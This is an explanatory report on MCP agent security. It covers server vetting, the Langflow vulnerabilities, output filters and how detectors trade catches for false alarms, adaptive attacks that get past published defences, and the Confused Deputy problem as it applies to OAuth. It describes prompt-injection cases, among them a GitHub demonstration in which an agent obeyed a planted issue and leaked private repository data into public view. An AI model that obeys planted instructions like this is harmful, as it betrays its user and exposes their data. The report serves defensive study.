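Pinning keeps a server as it was on the day of the check, including any flaws nobody had noticed. Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, can offer its workflows to other applications as MCP tools. In late October 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed two flaws rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity that attackers could use without an account. One let them bypass the login, and the other let them run code on the server. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had both flaws, and only version 1.13.0 fixed them.

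IBM describes one of the bulletin's flaws as an incomplete fix to Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default and signed users in as administrators without a password. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) records an earlier flaw in the feature, from July, and advises upgrading to version 1.10.1 or later, or switching the feature off. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that after the earlier fixes, login tokens expired sooner but Langflow still issued them to anonymous callers. A company that upgraded to 1.10.1 in July and pinned it would still have been vulnerable, even though the release was recent and officially fixed.

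A company that automatically accepted only updates within Langflow's 1.12 series would have stayed exposed, because version 1.12.8, released on the same day as 1.13.0, still had the flaws.

Upgrading made `postmark-mcp` users less safe and Langflow users safer, so each upgrade needs its own check. The NSA recommends an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions and patch history, so that a company can at least tell which of its machines a newly disclosed vulnerability affects. It also warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have maintainers. A flaw in a pinned version of one of these servers may never be fixed.

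### Servers on someone else's machine

If the converter runs remotely, the company has no package to pin. The operator can replace the code at any time, and the tool list may look the same afterwards. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) concludes from the removal of sessions in July 2026 that a check when the client connects is no longer enough and that a gateway should inspect every call. Inspecting calls is a good way to control what the agent sends, but it doesn't reveal what the remote code does with that data.

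Outsiders often can't read the tool list either. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote servers from two public registries and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login before revealing their tools and six failed during the connection. A scanner could read the tool lists of the remaining seven and rated them all safe, but at least one offered no tools, so there was nothing to rate.

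Sohail calls this a trade-off between security and observability, because a login that keeps strangers out also blocks anyone who wants to screen the server. This is less of an obstacle for a company willing to open an account, which can then read the tool list itself. Of the 63 servers that required a login, 53 ran on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of its customers' servers, so a login there is weak evidence of the individual developer's care. The data are also old. Sohail dates them to June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the official registry's preview launch in September of that year.

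Sohail proposes a public log of tool definitions that operators can add to but not delete from. A host could compare the tools it receives with the logged versions and detect changes. This would help against descriptions that change after approval, but it would not catch a server that changes its code and keeps the same description.

Another kind of survey looks for servers that anyone can reach. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the internet-scanning company started looking, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that rise may reflect the scan's progress rather than new services. Among the first 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Judging by the tools' names, 687 services offered control of a computer, for example by running commands, and nine handled payments.

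Censys never called any of the tools, so it doesn't know how many worked or would have required a login when called. Some of the servers may also be decoys. One appeared to display a company's production settings and a large set of access keys, and Censys concluded that it was probably a trap for attackers. Earlier counts were much lower. Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 of them by hand, all of which listed their tools without a login. Bitsight, a security company, counted roughly 1,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these counts.

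Sohail's findings on logins and Censys' findings on open services are compatible because Sohail sampled servers that operators had registered for public use, while Censys counted servers that responded to an unknown client. Censys had no total to compare its count with, and neither study shows what share of all MCP servers is open.

An exposed server also isn't necessarily under attack. In November 2025, when there was less to attack, the monitoring company GreyNoise put decoy MCP servers on the internet and saw no attempts to exploit MCP itself, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited now contains six for Langflow alone, though neither of the critical October flaws was among them at the end of that month.

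### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the host check some of these claims itself. The server publishes a short signed statement of its identity, its version and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first tool call, the host confirms that the signature is valid and comes from a key on its fixed list. It also confirms that the key's holder may vouch for the stated sensitivity level, and that this level is high enough for the data in question. Even then, the host forwards calls only to tools that its operator has approved for that server, and it records each decision in a log that reveals tampering.

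The signature is better evidence of the server's identity than of whether the server has changed. It covers the server's name and version number but not its code or tool descriptions. An operator could change the code and descriptions, keep the version number, and continue publishing the same valid statement. Metere acknowledges that the scheme does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its approved tools.

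In Metere's own example, an agent uses Google's Gmail server to search messages and write drafts. The host refuses any request to delete the mailbox, even if the server offers that tool or a planted email contains instructions to use it. Google publishes no signed statement for this scheme, so the protection comes entirely from the operator's decision to register the server and approve certain tools. Metere, whose company makes the system, reports that the system refused every forged statement and every attempt to get around the list of approved tools in tests that a language model helped to write. These tests show that the gate applies its rules, but not that the rules admit only safe servers.

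### The dispute over local servers

A server on the user's machine poses a security risk before the agent calls any tool. The host starts the server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (the STDIO transport). The official development kits pass the command to the operating system without checking what it does. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any program with the user's permissions.

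OX Security calls this a critical vulnerability in the design of MCP and estimates that it affects up to 200,000 servers. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text triggered the flaw without any action by the user. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes them as saying they made more than 30 disclosures, which led to ten CVE entries. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, they asked Anthropic to change the protocol so that the kits would accept only commands declared in advance, block risky programs by default and require developers to opt in before using variable arguments. They also proposed that marketplaces require signed manifests from verified developers.

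Anthropic declined and, according to OX Security, replied that the behaviour was expected, that STDIO's way of running commands is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for cleaning any input that reaches it. ARMO, another security company, accepts the findings but objects to the framing, because many ordinary development tools have run commands from project files for years. Cantina points out that the MCP project, in its own guidance, treats local setup as a risk of arbitrary code execution and asks for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing.

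Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* argues that the "by design" defense assumes one trusted developer running one trusted server. Agents now take tool descriptions from public registries and read text from web pages and support tickets, so text written by strangers can end up in a command.

A transport that starts programs has to run commands, so Anthropic is right that the feature works as intended. Most of OX Security's ten cases are applications that let outside input reach the command, an error Anthropic says is the developers' responsibility. But when so many separate products make the same error, a safer default in the shared kit would prevent more harm than another warning in the documentation. A safer default wouldn't remove the problem, though. In one of the ten cases, the product already had a list of permitted commands, and the attack got past it through the arguments to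 a permitted program that downloads and runs packages.

A local server can read the user's files from the moment it starts, even if its only tool converts euros to dollars. The reviewer therefore has to approve the exact command that starts the server as well as the tool, and a sandbox should limit what the server can reach.

### Why vetting cannot be enough

The case that no amount of vetting makes an agent safe has four premises:

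1. *A check covers one version of a server, and only the problems that the checker looked for.* The exclusions in both scanning studies bear this out.
2. *The server, or what people know about it, can change after the check.* The publisher of `postmark-mcp` changed the code, while in Langflow's case old code turned out to be unsafe.
3. *An honest, unchanged server with no flaws can still deliver a stranger's text to the model.* A mailbox server that returns the planted email is doing its job.
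4. *The model may act on that text through any other tool it has*, including the payment tool.

The first two premises are matters of degree. A company that audits a local server, pins the version, runs it in a sandbox and follows new disclosures can make an unpleasant surprise fairly unlikely. If the argument rested only on these two premises, the answer would be more and better vetting.

Better vetting doesn't affect the third premise, unlike the others. To remove the planted email, the mailbox server would have to judge the email's contents, and it would then be filtering email as well as fetching it. The NSA therefore advises against implicitly trusting a tool's output, even if the tool has passed a review.

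The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. The best models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests followed planted instructions less than 2% of the time, and a future model might do better. But the company would then be protected by the model's resistance rather than by its own checks on servers. The argument therefore succeeds against vetting as a complete defence, but it gives no reason to skip vetting, since a malicious server can do harm without misleading the model.

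### Allowlists as the first filter

An allowlist names the servers, and preferably the individual tools, that a host may use, and the host blocks everything else. Its advantage over scanning is that it blocks attacks from unlisted servers without having to detect them.

A short list also makes the other checks practical. When four out of five alerts are false, nobody can follow up all the alerts from 19,000 repositories, but a security team can follow up those from a dozen servers. It can also ask Postmark whether a package is really its own, install the package in a sandbox and read the changes before each upgrade. Trent recommends combining an allowlist with exact version numbers and treating any server outside it as unauthorised. A company with such a list would have known where to look on the day of the Langflow disclosure.

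The people who write the list can approve unsafe servers by mistake. Most companies would have approved Google's database server while it still had the request-forgery flaw, and many would have approved Langflow. A careless reviewer could have added `postmark-mcp` because of its name. Staff may also install servers without asking, which the Coalition for Secure AI counts among the threats specific to MCP. The NSA therefore suggests that companies regularly scan their networks for unauthorised servers.

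Blocking individual tools makes an agent less useful, because it can no longer pick up a new tool when a task calls for one. This matters little for a bookkeeper's assistant, whose work changes little from month to month. A research assistant that needs a different source every day would be affected more, and its operator would have to review new servers quickly or accept weaker checks.

Even so, an allowlist is the best available first filter, because it blocks servers that nobody has examined, which are the great majority. The company could approve the converter's one conversion tool, pin its version and let it contact only its exchange-rate source. But the company would also have to approve the mailbox and payment servers, since the assistant can't reconcile invoices without them. The allowlist therefore wouldn't stop the attack in the planted email, which involves only approved servers.

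## Filtering what tools and agents return

Stopping the planted email requires examining what the approved mailbox server returns. An output filter examines text from a tool or an agent before anything else uses it, then passes it on, alters it or blocks it. The filter usually runs in the host or in a gateway.

Companies use output filters to keep hostile instructions out of the model and to keep private data from leaving, and a filter built for one purpose can miss failures of the other kind. A leak filter would not catch the assistant obeying the planted email and changing a supplier's bank details, because no secret leaves the company. If the assistant sends a customer list to the wrong address by mistake, there is no hostile instruction for the other filter to detect.

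### What each kind of filter can detect

A *schema check* compares a result with a declared format. The ledger server's results might have to contain an invoice number, an amount, a date and a supplier's name, and the host would reject a page of prose where the amount should be. But the name is free text chosen by the supplier, so a record can contain an attack there and still pass the check. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, put test attacks in a similar field, the product names in a simulated shop's catalogue. The NSA recommends length limits and scans for forbidden keywords. Length limits leave an attacker less room, but an email body has to allow long, free text.

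*Redaction* removes or masks sensitive strings, such as card numbers and access keys. It works best on data with a fixed pattern and will miss sensitive information in ordinary prose, such as which client is about to leave. It can also remove data the task requires, such as the account number an assistant needs to pay an invoice.

The NSA also suggests using an outgoing proxy that permits connections only to specific addresses, to keep data from leaving. This blocks a server from contacting an unknown machine, but does much less to stop it from sending data to a bad recipient through a permitted service. The `postmark-mcp` package added an extra recipient to emails it was supposed to send, and in the WhatsApp demonstration the messages left through the trusted WhatsApp server. To stop these attacks, a proxy would have had to check the recipients as well as the service.

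*Marking text as data* causes no false alarms because it doesn't block anything, but it works only if the model follows the marks. One version, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

A *trained classifier* is a small model that scores how much a text looks like an attack. The operator sets a threshold, and the host blocks anything that scores above it. Most classifiers don't receive the user's request along with the text, so they may not be able to tell a legitimate order from an attack with the same wording. For example, "Update the supplier's bank details" could be a legitimate order from the bookkeeper or an attack from a stranger.

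A *second model that reviews results* can make that comparison. Given the user's request and the tool's result, it judges whether the result tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. This requires another model call per result, and the reviewer has to read the hostile text, which may steer it too. Its instructions may also limit what it looks for. Liu asked two reviewing models about unwanted actions, and one of them caught only 1% of the injections that just changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu didn't try other instructions, so a broader question might have caught more, perhaps with more false alarms.

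All these methods deal with a text at one moment. Following it afterwards, as the agent copies it into other calls, requires information-flow tracking.

### Few attacks among many honest results

Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results, of which 100 are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of the hostile results but wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. The filter stops 90 attacks and misses 10, and it also blocks 999 honest results. A person checking the alerts therefore reads about eleven honest results for every attack.

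If *h* is the hostile share of all results, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the hostile share of blocked results is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*). When *h* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. For half the blocked results to be hostile, the filter in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one harmless result in 1,100.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) mentions a classifier, PromptSentinel-X, that achieved 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false-alarm rate on 465 test records. In the stream of 100,000 results, a filter that let everything through would be more accurate, at 99.9%. The 0.5% is a rough estimate because it is based on at most two false alarms. If that rate held in practice and the classifier caught 98% of attacks, it would block about five harmless results for every hostile one.

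Liu measured how often detectors raise false alarms on the kind of text that agents receive in practice. Two benchmarks, AgentDojo (simulated office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (simulated customer service), include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attack, so every alert on the results was false. Across fifteen detectors, the false-alarm rate ranged from zero to over 90%. A detector called PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change.

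The next table applies Liu's AgentDojo measurements to the 100,000 results. For most rows, Liu set the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of honest results.

| Detector | Attacks missed, of 100 | Honest results blocked | Honest results blocked per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 18 | 999 | 12 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 31 | 999 | 14 |
| PIGuard | 98 | 999 | 476 |
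| PIGuard at its default threshold | 27 | 19,980 | 273 |

Blocking one result can stop the whole task. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30% of the benign AgentDojo results at its default threshold, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about a third of reconciliations that take 40 results each would have at least one wrongly blocked, if false alarms occur at random.

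At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo and flagged 0.7% of the honest results on τ-bench. The AgentDojo figure comes from 339 results, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.9% could still raise none in a sample of that size. The best detector may therefore raise few enough false alarms to run on every result, but a company would need to test it on a larger sample of its own results to find out.

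### A good score on one test

False-alarm rates are fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but detection rates are not. With false alarms held at 1%, Liu found that a detector called Prismor caught 72% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 15% of those in τ-bench, while another, Sheltron, caught 20% in AgentDojo and 95% in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, and 2% of those in AgentDojo.

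Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attack strings in Liu's main BIPIA test were in that data, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52% of the results containing those attacks and 56% of the results containing the other nine.

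Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, and Liu's search for exact copies found no attack text from either in its training data. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, so its training inputs took the same form as the benchmarks'. But it caught only 38% of the BIPIA attacks. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task.

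A buyer can therefore measure a detector's false alarms much more easily than its misses. The bookkeeper's company can run the detector over last month's harmless results and count the alerts, but to measure the misses it would need attacks that haven't been written yet.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu used attack texts that other researchers had already published, so the detection rates are upper bounds. An attacker who knows about a filter can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much this helps an attacker.

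The researchers tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. The defences covered four approaches: special prompts, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For each defence, the researchers adapted the automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

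The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

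Detectors did little better, with attacks getting past ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time. PIGuard did best, but 71% of attacks still got past it. In Liu's tests, its default threshold blocks about a fifth of legitimate results, so it may stop some attacks only because it blocks so much text of any kind. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

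MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the second run makes the same tool calls, MELON treats the tool results as the cause of those calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know about this design and 95% when they did.

These conditions favour the attacker. The automated attack on the detectors received the detector's score after each try. The sender of a planted email would see no score and might get only a few tries before somebody noticed. But an attacker can download several of these detectors and practise on a private copy. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every scenario was broken by at least one human participant, which is not the same as each participant succeeding every time.

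Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. They still consider detectors "a useful—but limited—component" of a defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. That seems right for the bookkeeper's mailbox, where most hostile email will probably be mass-produced. The results are weaker evidence of how today's models would fare, because the models behind these defences, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are now old.

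### What developers report for 2026 models

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its Claude models by setting. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later covered Opus 4.8. The July figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, which appears in the table, is a security firm that tests models.

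| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
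| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

The two Gray Swan rows are the most directly comparable, and the rate falls by more than half from one model to the next. Other rows are harder to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7.03%, but the tests were different, so these results are weak evidence about which model is more resistant.

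Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 79% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to break and others very hard, so an attacker gains more from finding a weak spot than from repeating the same attack.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive. If the scenarios were a random sample, it would rule out a true success rate above about 2.3%. But attackers will deliberately look for a scenario that isn't among the 129.

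In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it included, but it also mentioned malicious instructions that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow. Anthropic introduced two newer models on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September results don't cover its latest models.

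A company that runs its agents on other models can't rely on the low attack success rates against Claude. In their tool-poisoning tests, for example, Shaikh and Montaruli found far higher success rates against some other developers' models.

### When the text comes from another agent

The checker's report to the assistant raises the same problem as the email. The NSA describes this risk as poisoned output for downstream automation. Agents have produced output that the next agent or system may treat as "executable prompts rather than passive content". The NSA attributes the problem to implicit trust, where one agent accepts another's output as valid without verifying it.

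If the checker copies the planted passage into its report, a filter on the report has to catch the original attack text. But the checker may instead follow the passage and write in its own words that the supplier has changed banks and the assistant should update the account before paying.

A reworded instruction is harder for a filter to catch. The report may contain none of the phrases or layout that a classifier learned to recognise, and it no longer looks like something a stranger wrote. Sub-agents' reports also normally contain instructions. In this case the assistant asked the checker which invoices to pay, so a classifier that blocked every recommendation would make the checker useless. A reviewing model could also miss the reworded instruction, because the bookkeeper did ask for invoices to be paid. Labels showing who supplied each part of the report would restore some of the information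 lost in the rewording.

The NSA recommends logging and inspecting each output before passing it to the next stage, but says that security proxies made for MCP are still immature. In the invoice case, a strict schema would probably help more than a classifier. The host could require the checker to return only an invoice number and one of three values, "matched", "unmatched" or "unclear", which would leave no field for a new bank account.

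But the checker could still cause a payment by returning "matched" for a false invoice. A format check can restrict what one agent sends another but can't show that the answer is true, so the comparison with the original order is still necessary.

### Filters and better models, or less authority

Boris Cherny of Anthropic argues for combining better models with other defences. Willison (2026) quotes him calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The rest of his statement appears in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. There he says that a well-trained model, prompt injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode together reduce the success rate of attacks to about zero.

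This is attractive because the agent keeps all its tools and few attacks succeed. In the earlier illustrative example, the filter misses 10 of 100 attacks. If the model obeyed 2% of those 10, the company could expect 0.2 successful attacks in 100,000 results, or one in 500,000. Few security measures do as well, and companies routinely accept risks of this size when a single failure does little harm.

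Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the filter and the model fail independently. An attacker who adapts will look for a text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues found such texts even against several detectors. The product is therefore a much better estimate for attackers who send the same text to everyone than for one who targets this company. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

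Surapani and colleagues conclude that model alignment alone can't make agents safe, and that a system must explicitly authorise the actions agents take. They want the system to check at each tool call whether the right principal has allowed that action for that task. The Coalition for Secure AI warns developers against building overly permissive tools in the belief that the model will use them correctly. It says that trained refusals and safety classifiers are "not ironclad", and that an operator may later switch to a weaker model. A limit enforced outside the model still applies after that change.

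Suppose the payment server accepts only accounts that the bookkeeper has approved, and the assistant can't approve new ones. The planted email then can't redirect a payment, even if the filter misses it and the model follows its instructions. This protection doesn't depend on how often models comply or how many times the attacker tries.

Limits on authority create extra work and don't prevent all harm. The bookkeeper has to approve each new supplier. An agent that controls a web browser is much harder to confine than one that pays invoices, because to be useful it must be able to do many things nobody listed in advance. A dishonest supplier with an approved account can still submit an inflated invoice. Filters and a resistant model reduce how often attackers do harm within the limits, so the claim that *only* limits on authority can make the risk acceptable is too strong.

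How much protection the company needs depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If the assistant only drafts replies that the bookkeeper reads before sending, a good model and a filter with few false alarms are probably enough. But a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover, and the person who sends the planted email needs to succeed only once. For payments, the company should set the limit first and use the filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach it.

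## Whose authority a tool call uses

To limit what the assistant can do, the company has to know whose rights the payment server applies to each call. The server receives the same credentials whether the bookkeeper's request or the planted email led to the call, a problem that is older than AI agents.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, which also held a file called STAT. Tymshare's staff had changed the compiler to record in STAT which language features customers used. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

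SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer did not have permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone gets to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

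Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to put debugging output in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the licence.

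Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, with no way to specify which one a request should use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose. If the compiler chose the customer's authority for the debugging output, a request to open BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority that didn't involve files.

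Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. A visitor who needs a key has to choose one, and so knows which right they are using. Unix file permissions are ambient in this sense, because a program opens a file without choosing a credential to present.

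### An agent as the deputy

The bookkeeper's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the company's rights at the payment server, takes its task from the bookkeeper, and reads text that anyone can email to it. When the model requests a payment, the client automatically attaches the company's credential. The model doesn't choose the credential, so the authority is ambient.

Surapani and colleagues identify three ways agents differ from the classic deputy. An agent's decisions depend on the text it has read and are probabilistic, so an agent that ignores a planted instruction in fifty tests may follow it the next time. Its authority comes from more parties, including the user, the operator, the software that runs the agent, and any sub-agents. And the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, email or tool result, whereas Tymshare's customer put it in the command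 that ran the compiler.

The last difference makes Tymshare's repair hard to reuse. Separate parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could specify the right authority for each. An agent's model reads the bookkeeper's request and the email as one text. To choose an authority, it would first have to work out whose request it was carrying out, and a prompt injection interferes with that judgement.

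### How a remote server checks a call

For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose the company's ledger server is remote:

1. The client sends a request without a credential. The ledger server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorisation server, which issues credentials for the ledger.
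2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the bookkeeper's browser, and the bookkeeper approves the access.
3. The authorisation server returns a code through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for a *token*, a digital credential that the ledger server accepts as proof of the grant.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request.

These are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it. Several of MCP's rules therefore limit where a token can go and where it works.

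#### The audience check

When the client asks for a token, it must name the server where it intends to use the token. That server is the token's *audience*, and every server must reject tokens meant for a different one. Suppose the currency converter is malicious and requires a login. Its operator could take the token that the client sends to the converter and try it on the ledger server, but the ledger server would reject it because the token's audience is the converter.

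According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, naming the ledger server binds the token to it only if the authorisation server supports this feature. If it doesn't, the ledger server must verify some other way that the token was meant for it.

#### The ban on token passthrough

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. The payment server, for example, may have to call a bank's interface. To do so, it must get a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. Forwarding the client's token to the bank, a practice known as *token passthrough*, is forbidden.

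The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives several reasons not to forward the client's token. The bank might wrongly assume that the payment server had checked the token. The bank's logs might show the request as coming from the wrong party, which would hamper an investigation. If the payment server forwarded tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to extract data. And if the client's token also worked directly at the bank, the client could bypass the payment server's controls, such as limits on the number of requests.

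As a side effect of the ban, the payment server has its own rights at the bank and uses them on behalf of its callers, as Hardy's compiler did, so it has to check what each caller is allowed to do. The bank may also see only the payment server's identity, unless the two use a form of token exchange that records the chain of actors.

#### Consent in proxy servers

In MCP, a proxy server connects many clients to another company's service under a single identity. Once the bookkeeper has approved the proxy, the service may store that approval in a browser cookie and not ask again. If the proxy also lets new clients register themselves, an attacker can register a client and send the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for it. The service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the attacker's client gets access that the bookkeeper never approved.

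MCP's guidance treats this as a confused deputy problem because the attacker benefits from consent that the bookkeeper gave to the proxy. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved, and ask for the user's approval before sending them to the other company. Its consent page must name the client, list the requested scopes and show where the credentials will go.

#### State handles

In *state-handle hijacking*, someone else obtains or guesses the handle for the bookkeeper's draft reconciliation and uses it in their own calls. A server that checks only the handle will open the draft for them.

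The guidance says servers should generate handles at random and store each draft under both the handle and the user's ID, taken from the verified token. A lookup then fails if a different user presents the same handle. However, the server checks only which user the call is for, not which task. If the planted email gets the assistant to alter another of the bookkeeper's own drafts, the server accepts the call because the user ID matches.

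### How the rules tightened

MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The first framework, released in March 2025, adopted OAuth and required servers to validate tokens, but it had no explicit rule about a token's audience and did not ban token passthrough (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The June 2025 revision of MCP began requiring clients to name the target server, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its authorisation text introduced the audience check, the passthrough ban and the consent rule for proxies (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP therefore had none of these protections for its first seven months.

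The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol let clients request additional scopes as they need them. The assistant can start with a token that only reads the ledger. When it first tries to correct an entry, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token. The July 2026 text has the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. But the procedure never removes a scope afterwards, so a single correction can leave the assistant with write access for the rest of the job.

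The July 2026 revision also dealt with mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. The project's release-candidate note says this risk is greater in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. If a response identifies its issuer, the client must now compare that with the issuer it expected, a check the project describes as adding little burden. The revision also discourages letting clients register themselves, which the proxy attack requires, but keeps the option for older systems.

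In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) concludes that the July changes contain no fundamentally new authorisation concepts and mostly apply established OAuth practice more explicitly. This is reassuring because years of use have tested these practices. But OAuth was designed to control which application may use which service, and the new rules include no check on why an agent made a call.

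Authorisation is still optional for servers, although the official Model Context Protocol tutorial strongly recommends it for those that handle personal data such as emails. Local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment they run in instead of following the OAuth procedure. A local server that starts with a company-wide key can then use that key for every call, so it has ambient authority, much as Hardy's compiler did.

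The NSA slightly overstated the problem when it objected in May 2026 that the core specification has no mandatory rules for managing tokens over their lifetime. The specification only recommends short-lived access tokens, but since June 2025 it has required authorisation servers to rotate the refresh tokens that some clients use to obtain new access tokens. Dhamsania warns that older servers may not follow the newer rules, but does not estimate how many.

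### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that none of these rules would have stopped. Developers store code on GitHub in repositories, which may be public or private. Anyone can usually post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a demonstration account with both kinds of repository and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server.

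They posted an issue containing planted instructions on the public repository, then asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, plans to move abroad and private project names.

The server's code worked correctly. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because it was using the user's account. The NSA calls this blanket access, with rights to read and write in both public and private repositories. The NSA attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but in the original demonstration all the tools were trustworthy and only the GitHub issue was malicious.

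Invariant Labs published the case three weeks before the June 2025 rules appeared, but those rules wouldn't have changed the outcome. The agent used the user's own grant at the service the grant was meant for, so there was no stolen or forwarded token to reject. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users allow all calls and stop checking.

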